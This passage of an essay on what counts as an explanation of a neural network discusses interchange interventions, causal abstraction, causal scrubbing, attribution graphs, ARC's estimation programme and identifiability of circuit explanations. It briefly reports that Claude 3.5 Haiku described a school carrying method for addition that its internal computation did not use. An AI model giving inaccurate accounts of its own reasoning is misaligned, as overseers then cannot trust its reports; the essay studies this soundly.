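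In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations from which the expert's choice could be read very accurately. Altering the activations along this direction had a larger effect than altering them along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer matched the choice, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these results do not establish that the explanation depends on the expert's choice, though it may still use that information in some other way.

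### Interchange interventions

A more informative test predicts exactly what a change will do. An interchange intervention replaces an internal variable's value on one input, the base, with its value on another, the source. We then compare the network's output with a simpler model's output after the matching swap.

In network A, let the base be (3, 5) and the source (7, 4):

1. Run the network on the source and record h = ReLU(7 − 4) = 3.
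2. Run it on the base, where h would normally be 0, and overwrite h with 3.
3. Let the calculation finish, which gives y = 3 + 5 = 8.

Step 2 is an intervention on h in Woodward's sense.

One hypothesis is that h stores the excess of a over b, or zero if there is none, and the network adds this to b. The excess on the source is 3, so this hypothesis predicts that the swap will produce 3 + 5 = 8. Another hypothesis is that h stores a, and the network returns the larger of h and b. After the swap, h would stand for 7, which is larger than 5, so this hypothesis predicts 7. Both hypotheses give the right answer for every ordinary input, but only the first correctly predicts the result of the swap.

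Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the simpler model predicts the network's output. The excess hypothesis scores 100%, but the other hypothesis's score depends on which inputs we use. If a and b can each be only 0 or 1, it is right on 12 of the 16 pairs of base and source, or 75%. If they can be any whole number from 0 to 9, it is right on 43% of the 10,000 pairs. A reported accuracy means little unless we know how the researchers chose the inputs.

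In a larger network, we also have to find out which activations to swap. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. It might start by adding the first two and storing their sum in a hidden unit. To test this, we can take the unit's value on the source (4, 5, 6) and insert it into a run on the base (1, 3, 5). If the unit does store this sum, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. If the output isn't 14, the network may not compute that sum, or it may store it elsewhere.

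A variable could be spread over any group of activations, so the number of possible places to look is enormous. The Stanford researchers used probes and similar methods to narrow the search. They also developed interchange intervention training, which trains a network to give the output that the simpler model predicts after a swap. This makes the network fit the explanation, so it helps build interpretable networks but doesn't show how an existing one works.

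### The definition of causal abstraction

Interchange interventions test for causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of matching interventions on the network. In a paper first released in 2023, Geiger and colleagues define it as follows.

Let L be the network and H the simpler model. An alignment map assigns to each variable of H a group of the network's variables, and specifies which values of the group stand for which value of the variable. The groups may not overlap, and the map may leave some of the network's variables out. It gives us a function τ that translates a complete state of the network into a state of H, and a function ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on H. Then H is a "constructive abstraction" of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

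τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where Solve(Lᵢ) is the state of the network after the intervention. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the simpler model. The definition becomes trivial if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment map combines at most three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They apply all three to the three-unit network above. They drop h₃, merge h₁ and h₂ into a pair, and then reduce the pair to a yes-or-no variable that records whether a is at least as large as b. The final model returns a if the answer is yes and b if it is no.

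Most people would probably describe a network that finds the larger of two numbers this way, and the description gives the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails when we intervene on the pair (h₁, h₂). With (3, 5) as the base and (7, 4) as the source, the swap sets h₁ to 3 and h₂ to 0. Since h₃ is still 8, the network returns ½(3 + 0 + 8) = 5.5. In the simpler model, the swap changes the answer to yes, so the model returns 3. By their own definition, the model is an abstraction only if we exclude interventions on its yes-or-no variable. The network calculates how far apart the two numbers are, adds this to their sum and halves the result, without ever choosing between them.

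Geiger and colleagues' main example does pass the test. The task is to decide, given two pairs of shapes, whether both pairs match or both fail to match. An obvious algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. They built a network by hand to implement this algorithm, and checked by computer that every swap had the predicted effect. Suppose the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is false. If we swap in the second pair's result from a source input whose second pair is two triangles, the output should become true, and it does.

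They also replicated an earlier result for a network that learned the task from examples. Inspecting its weights did not show whether it used the algorithm, because any trace of the two intermediate results was spread across many units. They used distributed alignment search to learn a rotation of the activations, which gives a new set of axes for describing them. Swapping values along these axes had the effects expected from the algorithm.

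Few explanations of trained networks fit exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. To apply it, we choose a way to measure how far the two sides of the equation differ, a distribution of interventions, and a way to summarise the differences, such as an average. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case, and so is the measure of fit that LIME uses, which covers only interventions on the input. Millière and Buckner regard approximate abstraction as the realistic aim for large language models. It gives faithfulness a precise meaning, which varies with the three choices.

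### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by making only changes that should have no effect if the explanation is true. The explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable, so we replace them with their values on other inputs and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

For example, suppose we claim that h in network A stores the excess of a over b. On the input (7, 4) the excess is 3, so replacing h with its value from another input with an excess of 3, such as (9, 6), should not change the output. The output is still 7. If we claim instead that h stores a, we should be able to replace h with its value from any other input where a is 7, such as (7, 1). That value is 6, which changes the output to 10, so the claim is false.

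Causal scrubbing also separates the paths through a network. In network A, b affects the output both directly and through h, so we can take b from one input for the direct path and from another for the path through h. This allows more combinations than swapping h alone, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Redwood Research applied the method to a classifier that checks whether brackets balance, and to a small language model's ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

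Causal scrubbing compares averages, so errors can cancel. Suppose we claim that h doesn't matter, and replace it with its value on an unrelated random input. If a and b are uniform between 0 and 1, the average output is still 2/3, although the network is now wrong on most inputs. Researchers usually compare the average loss instead. If the loss is the squared distance from the right answer, its average rises from 0 to 1/9, which shows that the claim is false.

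### Where the tests disagree

A third test checks an explanation one step at a time. We specify or learn how the network's activations correspond to the simpler model's variables, then check that each variable follows from the ones immediately before it, without tracing the effects of a change all the way to the output. A simpler model that passes is called a locally consistent abstraction.

Each of the three tests accepts some explanations that another rejects. Suppose a network averages the outputs of two copies of network A, but our explanation mentions only the first copy. The step-by-step test can accept this explanation, because on ordinary inputs the output equals b plus the first copy's h. An interchange intervention rejects it. If we swap a value of 3 into the first copy's h on the input (3, 5), the network returns ½(8 + 5) = 6.5, but the explanation predicts 8. Causal scrubbing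 also rejects it, because randomising the copy the explanation omits changes the output.

The reverse happens if we claim that the idle unit k stores the product of a and b, when it actually stores a. Swapping k's value never changes the output, so interchange interventions and causal scrubbing don't detect the error. The step-by-step test rejects the claim because a alone doesn't determine the product.

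Causal scrubbing on its own accepts an empty explanation in which every variable stores the whole input. Under this explanation no two different inputs are interchangeable, so there is nothing to swap and the explanation always passes. The other tests reject this explanation because they compare its output with the network's.

The tests also treat small errors differently. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and an explanation might describe the same calculation with slightly less precise arithmetic. Each step is almost exactly right, so the step-by-step test measures only a small error. Over a long simulation, the errors grow until the explanation's final positions are unrelated to the network's, and the explanation fails the other two tests completely. Compounding errors caused a similar difficulty for the proofs in Gross and colleagues' work.

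Full causal abstraction is stricter than the interchange test because it compares every variable after an intervention, so it would also rule out the claim about k. But researchers seldom have the explicit alignment maps this requires, and usually compare only the outputs. The strictest test may not always be the best one. The explanation that mentions only one of the two copies lets us derive every ordinary output correctly, and fails only for cases where the copies differed. It might therefore satisfy someone who wants a derivation, but someone who wants covariation with internal variables has to reject it.

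### Tracing and testing a large language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) combines derivation and intervention in a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It first traces how the model reached an output on one prompt, then checks that account with interventions.

Most of the model's own units respond to many unrelated things, so the trace uses a "replacement model" instead. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, describes how to build one by substituting an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the layers of ordinary hidden units. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy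 the attention patterns from the original model's run. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and they call the result an attribution graph. To make it readable, they remove the minor contributions and group related features by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The graph derives the output in far fewer and more meaningful steps than a forward pass, but it takes the error terms and attention patterns as given and doesn't explain where they come from.

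Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This last result is the most convincing, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly the capital the explanation predicts.

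In another experiment, the model wrote rhyming poems. At the line break before the second line of a couplet, it often had active features for words that could end that line, such as "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It often rewrote the rest of the line to lead up to that word. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

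The graphs can also contradict a model's description of its own method. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path estimating the sum and another working out its last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes they selected, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt. The 70% for poems therefore measures how often one intervention worked, not how often the method explains the model. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. To make the model give a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym, they set the synonym features to six times their normal activation.

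Copying the attention patterns hides part of the computation. When the model finds the opposite of "small", the antonym features seem to work partly by changing which earlier words the model attends to, and the graph cannot show this. Some of the checks are also weaker than they look, because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Later effects can disagree with the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

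Grouping features by hand is laborious and depends on judgement. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which prevented them from adjusting the groups to fit the results. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automatic method for labelling and grouping features, tested on one model and 15 reference graphs. The method produces useful groups but ignores how features influence one another, so two features with similar meanings could be grouped together even if they play different parts in the computation.

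## Whether a full derivation already answers the what-if questions

Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features to learn how its answer about Dallas depended on them. In principle, anyone with the model's weights could have calculated the same results. The weights and the equations that connect the layers determine what the network returns for every input. They also determine what it returns when someone sets an internal variable to a new value, because we can replace that variable's equation and keep the rest. A full list of the weights therefore seems to meet both standards, since it lets us derive every output and work out how each one depends on the inputs and internal variables.

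This does not apply to the trace of a single forward pass, which leaves out the what-if information. The two equations of network A contain that information and pass Woodward's test of invariance, and most people would probably accept them as an explanation of the network. The equations of a large language model are of the same kind and pass the same test, yet few people would accept them as an explanation of it. Millière and Buckner (2024) say in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that calling such a model a series of matrix multiplications merely redescribes what it does.

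One could deny that the list of weights is a proper derivation. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez cites Hempel's rule that a finite conjunction of statements about particular cases is not a law, and the list looks like such a conjunction. But the network's equations cover every possible input, and Woodward's account of explanation doesn't require laws. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings produce equally accurate models. This is a problem for someone who sees only a network's outputs, but a researcher who has the weights can read them.

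One could also deny that the list answers what-if questions. Grimsley argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that a deep network has too many interconnected nodes for anyone to intervene on just one, so nobody can find a pattern of dependence. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can intervene on a network at any point and with arbitrarily high precision, which few other sciences allow. Grimsley's argument is more convincing as a claim about human understanding, since the full pattern is too large for anyone to comprehend.

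The list does leave what-if questions about training unanswered. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives the example of facial recognition systems that were much less accurate on darker-skinned faces. Researchers traced the difference to training data of mainly lighter-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced it. Nobody could have learned this from the finished weights. However, most explanations of how a trained network works don't answer questions about training either, so this omission can't be the reason for rejecting the list.

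Erasmus and colleagues would accept the list as an explanation, since they hold that complexity never disqualifies one. Anyone who rejects the list has to concede that derivation and covariation, as stated, are not enough even together. Demanding more faithfulness won't help, because a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin observed in a passage Páez quotes.

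### A valid explanation that is not a good one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid the choice by separating valid explanations from good ones. They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the neural network and not the software around it.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real things inside the network. In an everyday case, "the aether pushed the bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
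- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a chain of steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the steps. An account of atoms that vibrate harder and move further apart supplies them.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could contradict.

A network's own trace meets all four conditions, so they count it as a valid explanation. To judge whether it is also a good one, they assess it against a list of explanatory virtues drawn from Bayesian statistics, the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel.

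| Virtue | What it requires | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, descriptiveness | The explanation fits the observations, together and one by one | Yes |
| Precision, power | Its predictions rule out a lot, for the observations together and one by one | Yes |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions | Yes |
| Falsifiability | It makes testable predictions | Yes |
| Co-explanation, unification | It connects observations, beyond predicting each one separately | No |
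| Simplicity | It posits few things, or has a short description, or a short program can generate it | No |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that were unavailable when someone devised it | No |
| Hard to vary | No small change would give a better balance of accuracy and simplicity | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles about networks | No |

They also list the prior probability of an explanation, which the trace does not refer to. They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, and conclude that the trace is not a good explanation.

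In some of these verdicts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to treat the trace for one input and the whole network as the same thing. They call the trace accurate and precise because it completely represents the model, but only the full set of equations does that. The full set also predicts the output for every new input, so by their definition it should count as fruitful. Their formula for co-explanation compares how well an explanation predicts the observations jointly with how well it predicts them separately, so, oddly, an explanation that predicts each one with certainty scores zero, however unified it is. Their most serious remaining complaint about the full network is that it is too complex.

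Their framework does not easily support that complaint. In it, a property is a virtue only if it makes an explanation more likely to be true. The list of weights is certainly true of the network, while a shorter account is usually only approximately true. Simplicity may help us choose between two rival short accounts, but it can't give us more reason to believe either of them than to believe the list. If we still prefer a short account, it must be because of what we can do with it.

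### Brevity

An absolute limit on the length of an explanation fits our judgements better than a requirement that it be shorter than the network it explains. An absolute limit would allow the equations of network A and exclude those of a language model. Requiring the explanation to be shorter than the network would rule out the list of weights, but also the equations of network A, since they are the network. With an absolute limit, we still have to decide how short is short enough, which presumably depends on who will use the explanation.

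Shortness is not sufficient either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't generally make it easier to understand. Suppose someone trains a network with a million weights to find the largest of several numbers, using random examples that a short program generates. The training code and the random seed let us reproduce every weight, so a few hundred lines of code describe the network completely. One measure of simplicity in the table is the length of the shortest program that can generate the explanation, and the list of a million weights is simple by that measure. But nobody would learn from the training code how the network finds the largest number.

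We can diagnose this using the classification in Räz (2024), *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, which sorts explanations by the part of machine learning they explain and the part they draw on. The training code explains why the network has these weights, but we wanted to know how the weights produce the output.

We could instead measure an explanation by the computation needed to use it, as Gross and colleagues do with proofs. The training code is then a poor explanation, because retraining the network takes far longer than running it. This measure works well for explaining average performance, since checking every input is slow, but not for explaining a single output. The forward pass is already quick, so the trace would count as a very good explanation of why the network gave that output.

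### Coarser variables

Perhaps an explanation must use coarser variables than single weights and activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express a similar idea using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying any information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and the steps it performs on them, and the implementation level covers how hardware carries out those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the trace at the implementation level, where we already know nearly everything, and want explanations at the other two.

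Explanations that use coarser variables generally answer fewer what-if questions. If we judged explanations only by how many of these questions they answer, we would always prefer the equations, as Weslake and Franklin-Hall's objection about explanatory depth implies. The preference for coarser variables doesn't follow from the covariation standard, so we would have to add it as a separate requirement.

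Poor explanations would still qualify. "The model predicts the next token" is about as coarse as a description can be, and Millière and Buckner think it settles no more than a description in terms of matrix multiplication. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a method that sorts inputs into clusters and treats the network's output for one typical member as its output for the whole cluster. The result is simple and testable, but it doesn't show how the network gets from input to output.

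How coarse an explanation should be also seems to depend on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". Someone who must guarantee that a critical system is safe may need much more detail than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly. If so, there is no single level of description at which a network counts as explained.

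### An explanation that contains only the answer

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. At first it concerned only a network's average output. The shortest explanation of that average is the number itself, and ARC realised that an explanation containing just this number would satisfy the principle, because the estimator could read it and return it. Such an explanation would be true and give the right answer immediately, but it would not show why the average has that value.

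ARC repaired the principle by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring accurate estimates of the average output across randomly chosen contexts. In network A, for example, we can let a be uniform between 0 and 1 and treat b as the context. For a given b between 0 and 1, the average output is

(1 + b²)/2

which rises from 1/2 to 1 as b goes from 0 to 1. Someone who knew only the overall average of 2/3 could not work out this curve. An explanation can't contain a separate answer for every context either, if there are enough of them. A context of 100 bits can take about 10^30 values, while the principle allows the explanation's length to grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

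This repair adds covariation to a programme built on derivation. The estimator has to track how the average output changes with the context, much as Woodward's formula for the charged wire shows how the field changes with distance. ARC introduced the context to close a loophole, and the comparison with Woodward is an interpretation, not part of ARC's argument.

The context can be some or all of a network's weights instead of an ordinary input. In its work on wide random networks, ARC treats all the weights as the context, so the estimator has to be accurate on average over all such networks. In its work on networks with one hidden layer and a trained output layer, ARC treats the hidden layer's weights as the context. The estimator then has to handle changes inside the network as well as changes to its inputs.

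Unlike Woodward's standard, the principle doesn't require a context to be an intervention on a cause. It also differs in requiring accuracy only on average over random contexts, so an estimator may fail badly on a few, and someone choosing questions deliberately might find them. ARC accepts this because it claims only that understanding a network's structure should let us answer questions that nobody has selected adversarially.

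The principle also lets us distinguish a network from its explanation. The estimator always receives the weights, so if they were a sufficient explanation, it would never need anything else. But it isn't allowed to sample. It could deduce the answer by running the network on every input, but its time limit allows this only when the required error is very small. To make a rougher estimate in less time, it generally has to use something about the network's structure. The distinction depends on the ban on sampling, so it is only as clear as that ban.

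### Proofs that hold for any weights

Compact proofs have a similar feature. The argument behind each of Gross and colleagues' programs holds for any weights the architecture allows, so if we change a weight, we can run the same program again and get another valid bound.

Suppose we give the hidden unit in network A an adjustable weight w, so that

y = wh + b

The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and we round the output to the nearest whole number. Since h is never more than 9, the output is never off by more than 9 times the difference between w and 1. If that product is less than 0.5, our program reports an accuracy of 100%. Otherwise it reports 55%, the share of input pairs where a is no larger than b, which makes h zero and leaves w with no effect. These bounds are valid for every w.

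When w rises from 1.05 to 1.06, the guaranteed accuracy the program computes falls from 100% to 55%, although the network still gets 99 of the 100 pairs right and fails only on (9, 0). Changing w in the program therefore answers a what-if question about how much accuracy the argument can guarantee, which can fall sharply while the network's behaviour barely changes.

A proof that holds for any weights isn't necessarily explanatory, because a program that tries every input also works for any weights. A compact proof also holds for any weights but takes much less computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the method promising because it measures accuracy and simplicity directly. Jaburi is not neutral, since he worked on the proofs about networks that combine rearrangements.

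Under both programmes, then, an explanation must give correct results over a range of cases with less work than running the network on all of them. The full list of weights gives the results but saves no work, which seems a better reason to deny that it is an explanation than its length alone. In network A there is almost no work to save, which may be why its equations already seem explanatory.

### Whether a person has to understand the explanation

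ARC counts the work done by an algorithm rather than by a person, and it accepts explanations as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to us. Most interpretability research aims for a partial, human understanding of networks, but ARC aims for a full, algorithmic one because it believes that networks contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would produce a catastrophic output, so that developers can train the model to produce such outputs less often. Developers need only a reliable estimate for this, so nobody has to understand the structures behind it.

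Páez thinks we should ask whether people understand networks instead of asking for scientific explanations of them. He treats understanding as success in using what one knows. In an example he takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student knows that rising carbon dioxide causes global warming but can't say how. The student can give the right answer in a test but does not yet understand why the planet is warming. Páez also draws on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that understanding something means being able to tell what would happen if things were different. On this view, a person has to be able to work out how a network's behaviour varies with what it depends on, and it isn't enough for the weights to imply this.

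This is why we react differently to network A and a language model, since we can answer what-if questions about network A in our heads. Räz makes a similar point about an applicant who asks why a system made a particular decision. The question is very open-ended, but he suggests we could answer it fully if the system were simple enough, for example, a linear model with few variables.

The proposal is less clear about people who have a computer. A researcher with the weights and the right software can answer any what-if question about a language model by running it. If this counts as understanding, the full list is an explanation after all; otherwise, we need a rule about which aids are acceptable. De Regt supplies part of that rule by requiring that people be able to build simplified models of the phenomenon, which someone who can only run the software may be unable to do.

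An explanation has to do more than satisfy people. Grimsley describes a system that Harrison and colleagues built in 2017, in which one network played the video game Frogger and another explained its moves in plain English. The second network had learned from recordings of people explaining their own moves. Its explanations sounded reasonable, but they did not describe what the first network had computed. Páez's criterion probably excludes them, because someone who relied on them would often be wrong about what the first network would do in a changed situation.

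A harder question is whether an explanation has to be true. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think that understanding requires correct what-if inferences. Páez thinks a simplified model that is strictly false can still give understanding if it is close enough to the truth for the user's purpose. Räz thinks that giving up truth threatens objectivity, and that letting each audience decide what counts as an explanation does too. He thinks we can't avoid either completely, but that radical dependence on the audience goes too far.

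Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people could understand what matters in a network's behaviour, given good explanations, enough time and suitable tools. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong version covers everything important, and its weak version covers most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make intelligible to us. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they leave arguing for it to future work.

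They also say that the length of such an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. ARC permits the length to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, if an explanation of a 1,000-parameter network fills a page, an explanation of a billion-parameter network could fill a million pages. An algorithm could use an explanation that long, but no person could read and understand it.

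### Whether the explanation is causal

Woodward's what-if questions are about interventions on causes, so it matters whether a network contains causes. Erasmus and colleagues think it does, and describe the signals between layers as causal interactions. Millière and Buckner apply Woodward's account to networks, and compare changing a network's activations to switching off a gene or stimulating part of a brain. In each case, researchers alter one part of a mechanism to find out what that part contributes.

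Buijsman argues that a network is a mathematical object and so, strictly speaking, contains no causes. Training fits a function to data, and we want to know how that function behaves. Networks are also software, which he regards as an abstract specification that a machine can carry out. The specification defines what counts as correct, so a malfunction is a fault in the computer, and the causes are in the computer too. Páez likewise calls causal talk about networks "purely analogical", and adds that each run of a program may use different physical parts of the machine.

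Buijsman nevertheless keeps most of Woodward's account. He thinks outputs depend on inputs and internal parameters in the way what-if questions require, and that this dependence explains the outputs even though it is not causal. One difficulty is that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so it is hard to say what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. To address this, Buijsman borrows a proposal by Sam Baron and colleagues for reasoning about impossible situations.

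For a network, we may need only ordinary mathematics. To find what network A would return if a were 7, we evaluate the same function at another input. Setting h to 2 at (3, 5) contradicts the equation for h, but we can replace that equation with h = 2 and study the new function, y = 2 + b.

The direction of explanation is a more serious problem for the mathematical view. As with the flagpole, the arithmetic of network A lets us deduce b from y as easily as y from b, and without causes it is unclear why b explains y and not the reverse. Buijsman answers that the direction comes from the network's link with the computers that run it. This suggests that the mathematical view still relies on causes to supply direction, one of the features the deductive-nomological model lacked. A defender could appeal instead to the order in which the network's definition introduces its variables, but would then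 have to say why that order matters to explanation.

Since a working computer and the function give the same answers to what-if questions, the two views disagree mainly about what is wrong with the full derivation. If a network is a causal system, we can object that the derivation doesn't pick out the causes that matter. If it is a mathematical object, the derivation is a proof, and we have to say why some proofs explain their conclusions and others don't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention an extreme case from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which can convince someone that a statement is true without giving any insight into why.

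### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is only about the word "explanation". Erasmus and colleagues call the full derivation an explanation that is hard to understand, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace a valid explanation that isn't good. They could agree about everything a particular network does and still use different labels.

Mathematics could settle whether a trained network always has an explanation that saves work. Someone would first have to define "mechanistic" formally, and then prove the matching sampling principle or find a counterexample. A counterexample would be a network whose average behaviour we can estimate more efficiently by sampling than by using any explanation of the permitted length. For that network, the list of weights might be the best explanation available.

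Experiments could test whether people understand a network better with a short explanation than with the weights. Researchers could give one group the explanation and another group the weights, with software for running and altering the network. They would then remove the software and ask both groups to predict the effects of changes that neither had seen. Van der Waa and colleagues' experiment with advice on insulin doses was a simpler test of this kind. Repeating the proposed experiment with larger and larger networks would show how quickly the explanations have to grow, which would help test explanatory optimism.

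The hardest case would arise if ARC succeeded, because an engineer might then use an estimator, along with an explanation nobody can read, to predict a network's failures and correct them. Páez counts success in fixing or improving a system as a sign of understanding, so he might have to say the engineer understands the network. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would ask whether the engineer could still predict the effect of a new change without the estimator.

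## Which internal variables count, and whether the explanation is unique

An explanation that shows covariation has to say which variables covary. In a neural network, the inputs and outputs usually have obvious meanings, but nothing between them is labelled. Researchers have to choose the internal variables, and different choices can lead to different explanations of the same behaviour.

### Network B

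Consider a second small network, network B:

g = ReLU(b − a)

y = g + a

When b is larger than a, g equals b − a, so the output a + g is b. Otherwise g is zero and the output is a. Network B therefore returns the larger of its two inputs, as network A does, but on the input (3, 5) its hidden unit is 2, while network A's is 0.

| Change, starting from a = 3, b = 5 | Output of network A | Output of network B |
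|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 |
| Raise a to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lower b to 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Set the hidden unit to 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Set the hidden unit to 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Raise b to 6, hold the hidden unit fixed | 6 | 5 |
| Swap in the hidden unit's value from (7, 4) | 8 | 3 |

Network A starts with b and adds any excess of a over b, while network B starts with a and adds any excess of b over a. Tests on inputs and outputs alone cannot tell the two networks apart, but any one of the last four rows can. If we used network B's explanation for network A, we would get all four rows wrong.

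This looks like a clear success for interventions. However, we got these results by treating the hidden unit as the variable to change, and we could have chosen another. Take network A with the idle unit k = ReLU(a), which has a weight of zero in the output. If the inputs are positive, k equals a. Now define a new variable that combines three of the network's activations:

v = h + b − k

v equals ReLU(b − a), which is what network B's hidden unit computes, because ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) always equals a − b. The output, h + b, also equals v + k. To change v without changing b or k, we overwrite h with v − b + k, using the new value of v. For example, on the input (3, 5), if we replace v with its value from (7, 4), which is 0, h becomes 0 − 5 + 3 = −2 and the output becomes 3, as in network B. Every other swap of v also matches network B.

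The same network therefore passes the interchange test perfectly for both explanations. The explanation starts with b if we choose h as the variable, and with a if we choose v. A ReLU unit never produces −2 by itself, which is a reason to be suspicious of v, but this doesn't lower v's score on the standard test.

The second explanation depends on the idle unit, k. Without k, only h and b are available at that stage, and the inputs (3, 5) and (4, 5) both give h = 0 and b = 5. Network B's hidden unit is 2 on the first input and 1 on the second, so no function of h and b could represent it.

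### Counting the explanations of a small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They fixed the behaviour to explain and the criteria for an explanation, then counted how many explanations met those criteria.

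The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. The main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation consisted of an algorithm made of logic gates and the parts of the network that carry it out. Two explanations counted as incompatible if their algorithms differed, or if they assigned the same algorithm to different parts of the network.

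Méloux and colleagues tested two common research strategies. One is to look for a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, by choosing which activations count as 0 and which as 1. They accepted a reading if every unit's value followed from the values of the units feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings.

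The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and search for it inside the network. A search for only two XOR algorithms found 159 ways to match them to the network's units with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. In a similar network that Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail, one algorithm computes "at least one input is 1, but not both" and another computes "the inputs are neither both 1 nor both 0". The same two units can carry the intermediate results of both algorithms, with 0 and 1 swapped. Most people would probably call these two ways of writing one explanation.

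Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. In the same network, one unit takes its input from two others, P and Q. P is 1 unless both of the network's inputs are 1, and Q is 1 only when neither input is 1. The unit can be read as "not P" or as "neither P nor Q". These readings disagree only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which is impossible in an ordinary run because both inputs would have to be 1 and neither could be. We could intervene to set P and Q to those values and see which reading fits better, but the criterion for readings uses only ordinary runs.

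Even so, many of the explanations differ in substance, and their number grows quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These counts are incomplete because Méloux and colleagues had to leave out the larger circuits.

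Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Large models also have to do many things with the same units, so they may have fewer explanations for each behaviour. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a large language model exhaustively, so we don't know how many valid explanations there would be in one.

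### What an unrestricted alignment map can do

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to individual units or groups of units. Distributed alignment search instead first rotates a layer's activations, then swaps values in the new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if any reversible function can replace the rotation.

They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

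1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations.
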